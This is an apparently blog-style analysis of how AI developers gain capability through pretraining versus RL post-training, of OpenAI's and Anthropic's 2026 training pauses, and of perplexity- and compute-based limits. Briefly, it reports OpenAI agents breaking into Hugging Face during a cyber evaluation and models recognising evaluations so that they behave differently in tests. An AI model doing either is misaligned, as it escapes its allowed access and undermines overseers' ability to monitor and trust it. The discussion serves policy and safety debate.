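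GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5. Transformer reports that, by Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas pretraining compute had grown in earlier generations. One reason was the chip shortage described earlier, since OpenAI by one estimate used 44% of its compute for inference alone. Another was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

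This matches the earlier example, in which more RL was better for small budgets and a new base for large ones. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and the large fall in log-perplexity by GPT-6.2 fits that forecast. But a more efficient training recipe could explain some or all of the fall, so the chart doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used.

### Did GPT-5 share GPT-4o's base?

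The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, all the differences between GPT-5 and GPT-4o came from later training, longer answers and better tools. Comparing the two would then be one of the best available ways to measure how much capability a developer can add to a single base model.

OpenAI's chart is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because two base models can have the same log-perplexity without sharing any parameters. GPT-4 and GPT-4o use different tokenizers, so they almost certainly have different bases, yet OpenAI's log-perplexity barely changed between the two. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is also inconclusive, since either a reused GPT-4o base or a new base smaller than GPT-4.5's would explain the lower compute.

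Outsiders therefore look for evidence in what a model knows, by asking it about events from different months and plotting its accuracy by date. If two models' accuracy falls at the same date, they probably trained on much of the same text. The decline is usually gradual, because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training text contains less about the newest events.

In one informal test of this kind, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear to share later training data that extends into the first half of 2024, which supports the idea that they belong to one line of models. GPT-5.2 was about half as accurate as GPT-5.1, with an especially large dip for events between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Some readers thought something had changed in pretraining, while others suspected that the model still had the knowledge but post-training had made it harder to reach. A model that says it doesn't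 know will also score lower than one that guesses, even if both have the same base.

A knowledge cutoff doesn't reliably show whether a model has a new base. Developers can add newer text to an old base through mid-training or continued pretraining, so a later cutoff doesn't prove that they started again. Models with the same cutoff can also have different bases. The two sizes of Olmo 3, for example, drew on the same collection of text, but each has its own parameters.

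Version numbers are no better as a guide. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which sounds like a minor update. The base model for GPT-5 seems to have been no better at predicting code than GPT-4's, although the name suggests a new generation. The SemiAnalysis claim is plausible for o1 and o3 and fits what is known about GPT-5, but it remains an inference without a statement from OpenAI.

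### Upgrades on a known base

The evidence is much firmer where a developer says which base it used, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero and the Olmo team did for Olmo 3.1 Think. The table sets these beside the less certain cases:

| Upgrade | What changed | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 base to R1-Zero | RL on the same base | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Olmo 3 Think to Olmo 3.1 Think | More RL on the same base | Disclosed by the Olmo team |
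| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Base log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 to 0.91 | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | Much better finished models, with little change in base log-perplexity | thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart |
| GPT-4o to o1, o3 and GPT-5 | Post-training, possibly on one base | SemiAnalysis's claim, with partial support from knowledge tests |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning training, possibly on one base | An assumption by Ho and Berg |
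| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 | A better base, and probably new post-training | thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart |

The comparison between the two Claude models depends on such an assumption. Ord attributed 6 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the hardest MATH problems to training. If Anthropic reused the base model, post-training added those 6 points at equal length. If it pretrained a new one, some of the 6 points came from the new run, and post-training could have added even less at equal length.

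## What a pause on one route leaves open

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its RL for two weeks, and Anthropic put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Neither company announced a halt to the other route. How much such a pause slows a developer depends mainly on how much it can still gain from the other route, which outsiders can rarely tell.

### What each company stopped

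| Measure | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, August | RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Other work, with no reported halt to pretraining |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run, August | That run, for longer than the two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale research, with no announced halt to post-training |
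| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | Safety and security research with the new model |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons for OpenAI's pause. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had also seen early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It used the two weeks to secure its research environments, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

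It makes sense that OpenAI paused RL in response to a break-in. During pretraining a model only predicts text, but during RL it may run code and use tools, so it could do damage before release. OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored code execution with tighter restrictions. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. If every attempt in an RL run needed that much extra compute, the same chips would produce about a sixth fewer attempts.

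Anthropic's reasons had more to do with the model it was about to create. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He says no incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

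### Whether post-training can fill the gap

A reader called Archimedes objected in the comments on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining new models and would spend the time and compute on post-training them anyway. In that case, the delay would be part of its normal cycle. OpenAI's history makes this plausible, since its finished models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the log-perplexity of its base models hardly changed.

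A developer can gain more from RL during a pretraining pause if it has done little RL on its current base. The made-up company in the earlier comparison of RL and new bases had spent 100 units of compute on its base and 4 on RL, and each tenfold increase in RL compute added 5 points to its score. Suppose its chips can supply 35 units in six weeks. Spending them all on RL would raise the RL total from 4 units to 39 and the score by about 4.9 points. If the company had already spent 100 units on RL, the same 35 would add only 0.7 points.

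The delayed run may also benefit from the wait. If recipes become four times as efficient each year, as tmychow assumes, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 17% more from the same compute. That adds about one point in the example, where ten times the pretraining is worth 15 points. The gain depends on research continuing during the delay, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small-scale research is continuing.

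But post-training the old base doesn't make the new one arrive any sooner. Everything the developer plans to build on the new base is also delayed by six weeks, unless it makes up the time elsewhere. The developer can reuse its RL problems, its training code and the old model's best solutions, but it has to repeat the RL on the new base. So the extra RL makes up for some of the loss during the wait, and less of it afterwards.

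Supporters of Anthropic reply that the delay was only one of several sacrifices. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic is also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data, and it now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The staff moves are the best evidence against the objection, because a company that planned to make up for the delay with RL would have little reason to take people off its RL team. They aren't conclusive, though, because a small team can use a great many chips.

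Anthropic had strong models to work on. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* says that the company had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones. None of this shows when Anthropic finished pretraining those models or how much RL they had already received.

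Tech Trenches also doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, because only Anthropic's own documents give the original November date. One of these is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay, but it doesn't show how much progress the company gave up.

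A few internal records could settle most of this. One would show when Anthropic finished pretraining its newest base model. Another, that model's RL curve up to November, would show whether more compute was still raising scores quickly. The most direct evidence would be a log of how Anthropic used the chips reserved for the delayed run. If it used them for a large RL job on a fresh base, Archimedes is largely right. If it used them to serve customers or run safety experiments, the delay probably set Anthropic back by close to its full length.

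Outside evaluators could check such records without publishing them. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to UNN, and Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies aren't yet giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

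### How much time these measures buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data also gives some reason to take short delays seriously. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the researchers believed much of the speed-up came from AI itself. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress on these tasks as twelve weeks did a year before.

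To slow this feedback, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Both training routes stay open during the wait, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting periods with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI development might speed up. In their forecast, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up research,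 but the reason the effect is small applies to any pause that leaves a close substitute available.

Some critics therefore want to stop both routes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland argues that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

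### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal would restrict one route for every developer. He wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to Free Press Journal, his example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He would also like a framework for setting later limits. He thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will improve as fast.

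If developers agreed not to build a base model with a log-perplexity below 0.70, the limit would apply whether a company reached that level with more chips or a better recipe. A cap on compute restricts only the chips. If recipes improved fourfold each year, a company under a fixed compute cap would have the equivalent of 16 times the compute after two years. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, gives this reason for preferring a limit on perplexity to one on compute.

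The same limit would not restrict post-training or longer reasoning. R1-Zero's large gains came from RL on a single base model, and a limit on that model's loss would not have affected them. If developers had agreed in 2023 to train no base model beyond GPT-4's level, OpenAI could apparently still have made most of its progress up to GPT-5.2. The main thing the limit might have stopped is the larger GPT-4.5.

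Experiments on RL suggest that a model needs the component skills before it can learn to combine them. This partly supports an answer Pachocki could give, that post-training only draws out what the base model already contains, so a limit on the base also limits the finished model. But no one can say how much remains to be drawn out of a given base. The "other measurements" in his proposal, which he hasn't specified, would have to cover gains from post-training.

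The right limit is also hard to choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart, and Pachocki says OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A limit of 0.70 might therefore hold back a harmless model or take effect just too late to stop a dangerous one.

Amodei prefers limits on capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says he would have a qualified government agency set thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values either. Tests of a finished model do pick up gains from RL and longer reasoning, but only after the company has trained it, and only for abilities that someone thought to test. Hindustan Times reports that models are also getting better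 at recognising evaluations, so they may behave differently in tests. A developer can measure loss during pretraining, before it knows what the model will be able to do, so the two kinds of limit make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A shared limit would have to mean the same thing at every company. If it were set in log-perplexity, a company whose tokenizer cut the test text into more tokens would reach it earlier with an equally good model. Bits per byte would fix this but not the differences between companies' training text, and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's private test set a special case.

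A cap on pretraining would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they want a good score. A company could leave most of its code out of pretraining, report a poor score on OpenAI's code, and train on the omitted code afterwards. Another could report the loss while its learning rate was still high, then lower the rate in a stage it called post-training. To prevent this, an agreement would have to define which training counts as part of the base and require a measurement after the learning rate has come down. It would also need several kinds of test text, kept secret from the companies that build the models.

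Supporters mostly want to start with companies publishing their perplexity scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in remarks quoted by thezvi, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around, and hopes other companies will publish theirs. Suleyman backs OpenAI's openness, and Altman wants the field to agree on common limits. thezvi says it doesn't matter at first if scores aren't comparable between companies, because each company's own trend is most useful. Those trends would show which companies are speeding up, but they wouldn't be enough to enforce a common limit.

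Anthropic may have had a legal reason to delay publication. After its stock-market listing, it was in a quiet period until 14 December, and thezvi notes that investors could ask why the prospectus didn't include the numbers.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports Reuters' finding that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would have to accept the same restriction while competing with one another. Pachocki had already called for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at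 maximum speed for much longer.

### Counting post-training compute in law

Legislators face the same problem when they use training compute to decide which models to regulate. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that efforts to regulate frontier AI in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the way to more advanced models. He saw evidence that this approach might be reaching its limits as companies turned to reasoning at inference time. OpenAI's base models have since improved sharply, so the growth of RL now looks like a better reason to change the rules than the possible end of pretraining gains.

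Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ for pretraining. If RL takes another 3.75%, as it did for R1-Zero, the total is about 9.3 × 10²⁵, and the model stays below the threshold whether or not regulators include RL. If RL makes up 20% of all training compute, the total is 1.13 × 10²⁶, and the model exceeds the threshold only if the rule counts RL as well as pretraining.

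A rule that includes RL must still define which compute counts. By the usual rule of thumb, including the compute used to generate attempts, as well as the compute used to update the model, raises the RL total by at least a third. For distillation, the rule must also define whether the teacher model's compute counts. Under any of these rules, the compute used to produce longer answers after release doesn't count as training compute.

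Regulators also need a rule for models that pass from one company to another. If one company pretrains an open model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 4 × 10²⁵ of RL, the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, although neither company used more than 10²⁶. A rule that adds the two amounts would cover this model. But once an open model is above the threshold, the rule would also apply to anyone who fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples, unless it exempts small changes.

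Amodei's proposed risk assessments don't depend on a compute total, but developers could dispute what counts as a new model. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. A developer that gives an old base ten times as much RL could say that it is only updating an existing model, even if the result is much more capable. To cover both routes, the law would have to require a new assessment after a large enough gain in measured capability, whichever stage of training produced it.
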